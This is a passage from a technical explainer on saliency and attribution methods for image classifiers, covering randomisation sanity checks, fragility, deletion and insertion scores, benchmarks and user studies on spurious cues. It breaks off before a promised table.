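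A pixel with the same value in the picture and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, because its value doesn't change between the two. With a black baseline, the darkest parts of the fleece in the photograph of the black sheep would get almost no attribution, however strongly their colour pushed the network towards "cow". A white baseline would allow the black fleece large attributions but give the white sheep almost none. As with fill values in occlusion, it makes sense to try more than one baseline.

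### Replacing the network with a random one

A saliency map can look convincing because it outlines the object, even if it reflects little of what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The *model parameter randomisation test* replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The *data randomisation test* trains a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. This network can only memorise the labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct ones. If a map for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

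"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether the maps change when a network's weights are randomised, using Inception v3 for photographs and smaller networks for digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly. The maps from *guided backpropagation*, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They strongly resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a classifier.

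The signs of the integrated gradients attributions changed almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, but the outline of a bird remained recognisable after they had randomised several blocks. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the image, so even random gradients give something that looks like the bird.

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, replied to an earlier version of this work, arguing that most of the apparent insensitivity came from how the researchers had compared the maps. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit image are black. With a black baseline, any network gives these pixels a value of zero, and the shared zeros push the rank correlation between two maps close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left these pixels out, the correlation fell to about 0.4, which is what two sets of random slopes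 give when multiplied by the same digit. When they kept the signs of the values, it fell to 0. This settles the statistical point, but they agree that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers. A user who sees only the absolute values could still mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changed the maps by comparing the gradients of all the classes and removing pixels that the comparison showed to be irrelevant to the chosen class. With this step, the product of gradient and input passed the sanity checks.

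### Problems with the randomisation test

Later work questioned these tests. On a picture of one digit against a black background, two maps may look alike because the evidence can be in only one place. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps for the trained networks marked the right object and differed from those for a random network. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the conclusions for images don't apply directly to text.

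A more basic problem is that the test gives noisy maps good scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that on the usual measure of similarity between pictures, maps made of unrelated random numbers get close to the best possible score. A method can therefore do well either because its maps are sensitive to the network's weights or because they are noisy, and its score doesn't show which. Gradients in deep networks are known to resemble noise, so the test favours the plain gradient over guided backpropagation.

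Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the intact lower layers don't respond to the grass in a picture, no later layer can respond to it either, so the grass should score low both before and after randomisation. In networks with *skip connections*, which carry values past a layer unchanged, randomising a layer may barely alter the output. In their tests on ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. They also found that guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test but outperformed three gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, when they covered parts of the picture and measured the effect on the output.

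Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing, so that noise counts for less. On VGG-16, this narrowed the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a scale of similarity that ends at 1. The other version doesn't compare maps with each other at all. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

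q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the original map, ê the map for the random network, and ξ the entropy of the attribution values, a measure of how evenly they spread over their range.

The rankings changed considerably. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on every network and dataset, and in some settings Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad scored slightly below a map of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistently each version of the test behaves under slight and severe changes to the inputs or the network. All three versions scored between about 0.5 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect, with the repaired ones usually somewhat higher, so a ranking of explanation methods based on such a test is weak evidence.

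The maps from every method they examined, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree when they randomised the network, so every method passes the test if any change counts as a pass. That weakens the original case against guided backpropagation, but there is separate evidence that its maps barely depend on the class, which would leave them unable to explain why the network chose one class over another. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical, while Grad-CAM marked the cat for the first class and the dog for the second.

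The choice of similarity measure still matters in recent work. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) completely randomised a vision transformer and compared the maps from before and after by their cosine, which is 1 when two maps are proportional. Integrated gradients fell to 0.628. RISE stayed close to 1, although its ranking of patches had changed, so the paper treats RISE's good results on other tests with caution. But RISE's cosine stayed high because it scores even irrelevant pixels well above zero, so two of its maps can be nearly proportional even if their peaks are completely different. The transformer's built-in map had a cosine of 0.963, but the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

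Researchers now tend to treat the test as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges the objections of Binder and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task. For a user, the most informative version is probably to randomise the whole network and see whether the map still looks persuasive, because if it does, the persuasiveness comes from the picture.

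### Small changes to the picture

Two pictures that look the same to a person, and get the same label, can have very different maps. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly and changed them without altering the label or much affecting the network's confidence. Even when they used random noise, which moved each pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

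Changes designed to disturb the map had a much larger effect. Ghorbani and colleagues started with a correctly labelled photograph of a trailer truck and altered it in up to 300 small steps to raise the map's scores in a chosen region. The network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the maps highlighted a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but it could still be manipulated.

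The toy classifier shows how this can happen. If dog b fades from 1 to 0.9, the score stays at 0.9 because dog a is still fully present. But the slope for a rises from 0 to 0.08, while the slope for b stays at 0. The usual stretching of the colour scale then turns a blank map into one that marks only dog a. If dog a had faded instead, the map would mark dog b. In general, a small change δ in the input changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the table of second derivatives, which records how each pixel's slope depends on every other pixel. With tens of thousands of pixels, many tiny effects can add up to a large change in the gradient.

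Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the maps aren't wrong. Each map gives the slope at its picture, and the slopes differ because the network's score surface is so uneven. But someone who asks what a classifier relies on in a photograph of a truck usually wants an answer that also holds for the same photograph with slightly more camera noise. A plain gradient map may not give one, and the simplest check is to add some noise and compute the map again.

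### The same outputs, a different map

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to all the input data in a way that left the model's predictions the same, but many saliency methods gave different attributions. They argue that a saliency method should have *input invariance*, meaning that it should respond to a transformation of the input only as much as the model does.

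Suppose one network receives pixels coded from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a second receives the same pixels coded from −1 to 0, with constants in its first layer that exactly offset the difference. The two networks give the same scores for every picture. If the slope at a black pixel is 3 in one network, it is also 3 in the other, so the plain gradient passes the test. But the product of gradient and input is 3 × 0 = 0 in the first network and 3 × (−1) = −3 in the second. Integrated gradients also gives different results if the user leaves the baseline at 0 in both, because 0 means black in the first network and white in the second. Setting the baseline to black in both removes the discrepancy. The test therefore mainly detects a careless choice of baseline in integrated gradients, whereas the product of gradient and input has a built-in baseline of 0 that the user can't change.

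*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies a similar test to the network's parameters instead of its inputs. It tests whether conclusions drawn from gradients survive rewriting the parameters without changing the function they compute. Whether a map of the input would survive depends on how it is calculated. Occlusion, RISE and LIME use only outputs, so with the same masks and fill colours they must give the same map for two networks that compute the same function. The plain gradient and integrated gradients also give the same map, because equal functions have equal slopes. Grad-CAM may not, since it uses the responses inside the network. In the modified VGG16 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, setting all the unused responses in the lower nine rows to zero would remove the false scores from the Grad-CAM map without changing any class score for any picture.

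## How explanation maps are scored, and which methods score best

Different tools often give different maps for the same photograph and classifier, so researchers score the maps to choose between them. Some scores measure localisation by comparing the map with a box or outline that people drew around the object. Others measure faithfulness, usually by removing the parts that the map marks and running the classifier again. The two can conflict. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road, a map that marked only the car would score better for localisation than one that also marked the road, but it would misrepresent the classifier.

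Faithfulness is harder to measure because an ordinary photograph comes with no correct explanation map. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that even a perfect outline of a bird isn't a correct map, because the network may base the label "bird" partly on the background.

No method scores best on every measure. RISE does well on insertion and stability, and Grad-CAM does well on the pointing game, but in some tests each does hardly better than a random map.

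### Scoring a map against the object

The *pointing game* uses only the highest-scoring pixel of a map. The map scores a hit if that pixel lies inside the box around the object, and a tool's score is its share of hits. RISE did well for a tool that uses only the network's outputs. In tests by Petsiuk and colleagues on ResNet50, it scored 88.9% on the photo collection PASCAL VOC, where CAM scored 90.6%, and 55.6% on the harder collection MSCOCO, where CAM scored 58.4%. VGG16 doesn't have the layers that CAM needs. On that network, RISE scored 87.3% on VOC and the best white-box method scored 80.0%.

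A high score means less when the object fills much of the picture. In the 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used, the boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, so a pixel chosen at random would count as a hit about that often.

The *energy-based pointing game* uses the whole map. It divides the sum of the positive attributions on the object by the sum of all positive attributions in the picture. A map with the same value everywhere scores the share of the picture that the object covers.

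This measure penalises RISE for giving high values to irrelevant pixels. Suppose an object covers a quarter of a picture, and RISE gives 0.9 to its pixels and 0.7 to the rest, as in the toy example. The object's share is 0.225/0.75, or 30%, against 25% for a uniform map, even though RISE ranked every pixel correctly. Debiased RISE would give the other pixels 0 and score 100%.

An explanation map can rank defective pixels above normal ones and still place most of its positive values outside the defect. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) tested 12 existing black-box methods on photographs of industrial defects. On one collection, RISE ranked a defective pixel above a nearby normal one about 96% of the time, more often than any other method. Yet only 3.1% of its positive values fell on the defect, compared with 2.9% for a random map.

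### Deletion and insertion scores

To test faithfulness, Petsiuk and colleagues remove a picture's pixels a few at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record the classifier's probability for the class after each step. The *deletion score* is the area under the curve of this probability against the share of pixels removed. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the classifier relies on, the probability drops early and the area is small, so a lower score is better. For the *insertion score*, they start from a heavily blurred copy and restore the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a higher score is better.

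With the toy classifier and the ranking a, b, c, the class score starts at 0.9 and is 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 after the three removals. Each step contributes the average of the scores before and after it, times the step's width of one third, so the deletion score is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.50.

| Ranking | Class scores during deletion | Deletion score | Class scores during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
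| a, b, c | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| a, c, b | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| c, a, b | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 |

The ranking a, c, b puts the sky ahead of the second dog. It gets the best possible insertion score and the worst possible deletion score, because one dog is enough to produce the label, but the label disappears only when both dogs are removed. A LIME explanation limited to one part could produce this ranking. Both scores depend only on the order of the parts, so RISE and debiased RISE, which rank the parts in the same order, always get the same scores.

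Petsiuk and colleagues reported the 2018 results below for ResNet50 on ImageNet. Danese and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and added two controls that don't depend on the classifier: a random map and a smooth blob in the middle of the picture.

| Map | Deletion 2018 (lower is better) | Insertion 2018 (higher is better) | Deletion 2026 | Insertion 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
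| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | not listed | not listed |
| Occlusion (sliding window) | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.192 | 0.655 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.134 | 0.718 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.130 | 0.736 |
| Random map | not tested | not tested | 0.152 | 0.352 |
| Central blob | not tested | not tested | 0.194 | 0.576 |

RISE came first on both scores in 2018, but it also used the most altered images, with 8,000 compared with 1,000 for LIME and 441 for the sliding window. In 2026 its lead over LIME was small. PartitionSHAP, a variant of SHAP that splits the picture into ever smaller blocks, almost matched RISE on insertion (0.734) and did far better on deletion (0.066).

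The central blob control reached an insertion score of 0.576, so much of any tool's insertion score may come from photographers putting the subject in the middle. The random map control beat occlusion on deletion, probably because it removes pixels all over the picture, and the resulting speckle disturbs the network more than a single covered region of the same area. A map can therefore get a low deletion score by damaging the picture without finding the evidence.

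A map's scores also depend on how sharp or spread out it is. Novello and colleagues found that a finer grid improved their method's deletion score and worsened its insertion score. They conclude that deletion rewards maps that highlight small regions sharply and insertion rewards spread-out ones, which would explain why RISE does so well on insertion. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports that blurring a finished map improved its insertion score and worsened its deletion score, although blurring adds no information about the classifier.

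These scores, like the maps themselves, depend on the fill value. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) points out that a black fill changes bright pixels a lot and dark ones hardly at all. Maps chosen to do well on a test with black fill often leave out dark objects, such as a dark dog.

Hsieh and colleagues avoid removal altogether. For a set S of input parts, they look for the smallest change that alters the label while leaving everything outside S as it was:

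ε(S) = min ‖δ‖ such that x + δ gets a different label and δ = 0 outside S.

A good map should mark parts for which ε, the smallest change that alters the label, is small, and leave unmarked those for which it is large. In the toy classifier, where any score above 0.5 means "yes", no change to a alone can alter the label, but lowering both a and b by 0.71 can. Computing ε exactly for a real network takes too long, so the score uses a small change found by search, which may be larger than the true minimum. Like EVA, this score measures sensitivity to slight changes rather than reliance on an object.

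### Judging masking methods by masking

The deletion test removes parts of the picture and reads the class score, as occlusion, RISE and LIME do. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that one could search by brute force for the removal order with the best test score, and that the result would itself be a kind of explanation related to occlusion. Similarly, for language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) states that the Value Zeroing method should in theory set the upper limit on deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability, because it directly measures the effect of setting features to zero.

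The advantage doesn't always hold. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compared methods on satellite and aerial images and found that occlusion had the highest average, 0.73, on the *faithfulness estimate*, a removal-based measure. But Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT came first on IROF, which is also removal-based. Occlusion also scored worse than a random map in the 2026 deletion test, so the size of the removed pieces and the order of removal matter too.

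This circularity is a problem when one takes the score as evidence of what the classifier relies on in ordinary photographs, but not when one only wants to know what happens when a particular fill covers parts of the picture. In the earlier example of a classifier whose score drops whenever there is a grey square in the sky, occlusion with a grey fill would mark the sky, and a deletion test with the same fill could confirm the mistake. Using a different fill for the test than for the map would help. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) suggests another remedy, which is to measure the shift towards one specific, plausible class. Existing tests count a change of prediction to any other class, including changes that only the unnatural picture causes.

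### Removing parts and retraining the network

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of an unnatural picture. In their test, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), they make a map for every training and test picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. The new network can learn that the plain colour carries no information, so if it is still much less accurate, the removed pixels probably held information that the rest of the picture did not.

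When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop in an ordinary deletion test of this kind, which involves no retraining, therefore comes from the pictures being unlike those the network was trained on.

They also built a small dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked those four last. Without retraining, removing features in this worst possible order quickly lowered accuracy, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

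On real photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, across three datasets and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad didn't beat random removal either, but two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. The first squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the second takes their variance.

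ROAR shows whether the marked pixels contain information about the class that a new network can't find elsewhere, but most users want to know what the original network used. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a faithful map marks the tag. Once the tag is gone, a new network can learn to recognise the horse itself, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy causes the same problem, because accuracy may not drop until every redundant part is gone.

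The test also favours smooth maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related test, ROAD. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing alone raised one method's ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM's. A network can fill in a few missing pixels from their neighbours but not a whole missing region, so gradient maps may score poorly partly because they are speckled.

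Hooker and colleagues didn't test occlusion, RISE or LIME, and doing so would have taken an impractical amount of computation. Making RISE maps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, with 8,000 masks each, would take about 10 billion runs of the network before any retraining began.

### The August 2026 benchmark

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, by Nishankar and colleagues, is the broadest recent comparison. It covers 13 methods, eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One network, ResNet-50, is an ordinary convolutional network, and the other seven are vision transformers of various designs, some with convolutional layers. For each photograph, the maps explain the class that the network predicted. Besides the pointing games, the benchmark uses these measures:

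- *Faithfulness correlation* removes a random set of pixels and records the sum of their attributions and the drop in the class score. It repeats this with other sets and calculates the correlation between the two quantities.
- The faithfulness estimate also correlates attributions with drops in the score, but works through the pixels in fixed batches, here of 448.
- *Max-sensitivity* makes small changes to the picture and records the largest resulting change in the map. Lower is better. The benchmark tried three altered copies per picture.
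- *Sparseness* measures how far a map concentrates its values on a few pixels.

The table gives part of the results. The averages and the worst cases are over all eight networks.

| Method | Pointing game, ResNet-50 | Pointing game, EfficientViT-B2 | Faithfulness estimate, average | Max-sensitivity, worst network | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 2.69 | 32 ms |
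| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.70 | 21 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 1.94 | 27 ms |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 1.45 | 11.0 s |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.67 s |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.90 | −0.07 | 3.18 | 1.5 s |

A method that does well on one network may do badly on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing game score on each network and compared the rankings in pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

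Grad-CAM's score depended heavily on the model. It scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 and a perfect 1.00 on three of the transformers, but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the roughly 0.61 for random points. EfficientViT uses *linear attention*, which lets every part of the picture influence every other part with relatively little computation. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that this mixes information from the whole picture into each cell of the final grid, so the cells no longer indicate where the evidence was. Occlusion, RISE and LIME don't use the grid, and they stayed well above the random level.

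The perfect scores are also weak evidence about the rest of the map. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on the network Swin-B, but only 0.51 when the benchmark measured how much of each map's energy fell inside the object's exact outline. None of the six gradient and CAM methods in this test scored above 0.60 on any network, while a random map scored 0.18. The test did not include occlusion, RISE or LIME. The classifier may well have used the background, so energy outside the outline isn't necessarily an error.

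Faithfulness correlation did not distinguish between the methods. Their averages all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.57). The settings probably explain much of this. Each run altered only 224 of the 50,176 pixels (less than 0.5%), scattered at random, which may barely change a good network's output. Each picture also had only 20 runs. With 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.23, which is close to the reported spread between pictures of 0.22 to 0.25.

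A similar measure works with larger pieces. Danese and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50 with randomly chosen patches. A random map scored −0.05, occlusion 0.31, RISE 0.38 and LIME 0.39.

RISE was the most stable method in the benchmark, and LIME was among the least stable. RISE's lead may come partly from its flat maps. Nishankar and colleagues say that attention rollout, a method that follows a transformer's attention weights, was very stable only because its maps were nearly uniform. RISE's maps were even flatter, with a sparseness that never exceeded 0.036, compared with 0.126 for attention rollout. Nearly flat maps can count as alike even when their peaks have moved, as in the randomisation test with the cosine.

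### Running times

The benchmark's times range from about 21 milliseconds for SmoothGrad to 11 seconds for occlusion, with Grad-CAM at about 27 milliseconds. These times depend heavily on the number of masks for RISE, copies for LIME and window positions for occlusion, which Nishankar and colleagues don't report.

In the benchmark, occlusion took 16 times as long as RISE, but with settings typical elsewhere, RISE would be slower. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 6,000 masks for RISE, and for occlusion a 16-pixel window with a stride of 8, which makes 729 positions on a 224-pixel picture, so RISE needed about eight times as many runs. The benchmark may have used a very small stride for occlusion, or run the altered copies one at a time instead of in batches. It may also have used far fewer RISE masks than usual, since Novello and colleagues measured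 8.4 seconds for a RISE map of ResNet50, though on different hardware.

The small differences in running time are also unreliable. SmoothGrad averages many gradient maps, yet it took less time than a single plain gradient. The times do support the conclusion that methods needing one or a few runs of the network are far faster than those needing hundreds or thousands.

Nishankar and colleagues write that "cost buys no fidelity", but the chart behind this claim plots running time against the pointing game, which measures localisation. On that measure, the slower methods do no better than Grad-CAM, which averages 0.88 across the eight networks, against 0.87 for LIME, 0.84 for occlusion and 0.78 for RISE. On the faithfulness estimate, however, RISE and occlusion average higher than Grad-CAM, and RISE has the best score on three of the networks. This isn't strong evidence for the slower methods,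 because the plain gradient has the highest average, LIME does badly, and the differences between methods just miss statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). The faithfulness estimate also works by removing parts of the input, which may favour methods that do the same. The benchmark therefore leaves open whether slower methods are more faithful, and people with only black-box access can't use Grad-CAM in any case.

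### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can put the evidence in a known place by building the test images themselves. Danese and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measured what fraction of the map for each class fell in the correct quarter. A uniform map would score 0.25. Kernel SHAP scored 0.85, occlusion 0.66, LIME 0.63 and RISE 0.28. RISE's low score probably again reflects the high values it gives to irrelevant pixels. The correct answer is only approximately known, because a classifier might treat grass in another quarter as some evidence for "cow".

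In another test by Danese and colleagues, a small network had to detect a checkerboard square among other patterns. With about 175 masks, RISE's highest-scoring pixel lay on the square in about 98% of pictures 512 pixels wide. With a similar number of masks, this fell to 25% in pictures 8,192 pixels wide, because each cell of the mask grid was much larger than the square. Their own method, which starts with large blocks and subdivides the ones that matter, found the square at least 99.5% of the time at all sizes. Both the method and the test are theirs, but the comparison shows that coarse masks miss small evidence in large pictures.

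*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) bases the correct attributions on the network's behaviour rather than on where the evidence should be. Its pictures are silhouettes of artificial birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The correct attribution for a part is the drop in the class score when that part is removed. The training pictures included birds with parts missing, so removing a part doesn't produce a picture unfamiliar to the network.

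On these silhouettes, the ranking of methods depended on the measure. LIME came last of six methods for overlap with the correct attributions, scoring 0.29 against 0.38 for integrated gradients. But it came first for ranking relevant pixels above others, scoring 0.93, while integrated gradients scored 0.51, close to chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME's superpixels separate the bird from the background well but don't divide the credit correctly among the bird's parts. When they turned the birds' outlines into time series, RISE did best on all three measures.

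Their third test used a table with three columns, and the plain gradient was almost perfect, with an overlap of 0.98 against 0.56 for LIME. This is largely because they defined the correct answer by lowering each value by one hundredth of its range and recording the change in the score, which is nearly the same calculation as the gradient. The definition for the birds is also biased, because it is occlusion with perfectly cut parts. If either of two parts were enough for the class, both would have a correct attribution of zero. Kernel SHAP would give each of them credit, and the test would count that as an error.

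## Whether the explanations reveal a classifier's wrong reasons

A map can score well on these tests without helping anyone find a fault. One of the most important faults is reliance on a *spurious cue*, a feature that accompanies a class in the training data but has no real connection with it, such as the copyright tag in the horse pictures. Discovering a cue that nobody suspects is harder than confirming that the classifier uses a suspected one, and a map that helps with confirming may not help with discovering. Success at confirming is therefore only weak evidence that a map can reveal unsuspected cues.

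### Huskies and wolves

In a well-known experiment in the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

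"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports an experiment with a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

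| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named the snow only after seeing the explanations. But no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow anyway after being asked how the classifier worked. The cue was also easy to see. The classifier's only two mistakes were on the two photographs that broke the pattern, and 12 students had already guessed that it used the snow from the predictions alone. A second look probably doesn't account for the whole change, but we can't tell how much of it LIME caused.

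*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes later experiments that did include control groups. One used similar photographs of huskies and wolves. Some participants saw explanations, some saw none, and some saw maps of whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the classifier. After five training examples, they predicted the classifier's answers on seven new ones. Participants who saw the uninformative maps predicted less accurately than those who saw no map. A study without a control group may not detect this kind of harm from a poor explanation.

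### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Another study in the LIME paper used a fault that was already in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of online discussions. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with this kind of fault. Participants in an earlier study had looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection without noticing the problem.

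Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject to estimate how well the classifier would do outside its original dataset. They also trained another version of the classifier after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little that applied outside the newsgroups, even though someone choosing by test accuracy would have picked it.

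Ribeiro and colleagues then asked crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers saw explanations for both classifiers side by side, with up to six words for each of six posts. Most picked the cleaned classifier. They chose correctly most often when LIME supplied the explanations and SP-LIME selected the posts.

They also did well with a simpler method, which removes the most influential words one after another until the label changes. This method is close to probing by a rule. The study is therefore good evidence that lists of influential words help people choose a classifier, but weaker evidence that the lists need to come from LIME.

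Other crowd workers repaired the original classifier. Each saw ten explained posts, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked words to delete. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words and showed the new explanations to other workers. After three rounds, which took each worker an average of 3.6 minutes per round, the classifiers were more accurate on the web pages, although no worker had seen those pages. When SP-LIME selected the posts, workers removed about 200 words over the three rounds.

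This is the strongest evidence for using LIME to find faults, but it may not apply to pictures. Anyone who sees "Posting" on a list of words can tell that it has nothing to do with religion, whereas someone looking at a highlighted superpixel still has to work out which of its properties mattered.

### Planted backgrounds and wrong labels

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 attribution methods on an image classifier with a planted fault. They put every bird in the training set in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell skies from bamboo forests with 97% accuracy when the images contained no animals, so it had learned to use the background.

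They then compared each method's maps with a mask of the background, using *structural similarity*, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. LIME scored 0.59, and 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08, although they had done far better than the other methods in the remove-and-retrain test.

All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 on a looser comparison, which weights the mask by the method's own map of the background without an animal. A method can pass this test by marking the same few background details both times. Even so, the researchers could use most of the methods to confirm a fault when they knew where to look. The tests didn't include occlusion, RISE or class activation maps.

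The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network with the labels of 10% of the training pictures swapped, then compared its maps of those pictures with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. A map that outlines a bird can look much the same whether the network has learned to label it a bird or a dog.

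They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, along with the predicted breeds and maps from one of three gradient methods. They rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
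| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers are median ratings. Most testers of the classifier that relied on the background noticed that its maps marked unexpected parts of the picture, but they didn't reject it as firmly as the classifiers with other faults. They judged those other classifiers mainly by whether the predicted breeds were right. Checking the labels is sensible when they are visibly wrong, but it doesn't help with a classifier that gets the right answer from a spurious cue. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people may rely less on the labels in tasks they know less about.

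### Known and unknown cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, distinguished confirming a suspected cue from discovering an unknown one. They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, arthritis from knee X-rays, and dog breed from photographs. In each case they attached a cue to one class: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background.

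They probed whether a network relied on a cue by adding the cue to pictures that the network had put in other classes and counting how often its answer changed to the class with the cue. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

The table gives the structural similarity for the plain gradient and the hospital tag.

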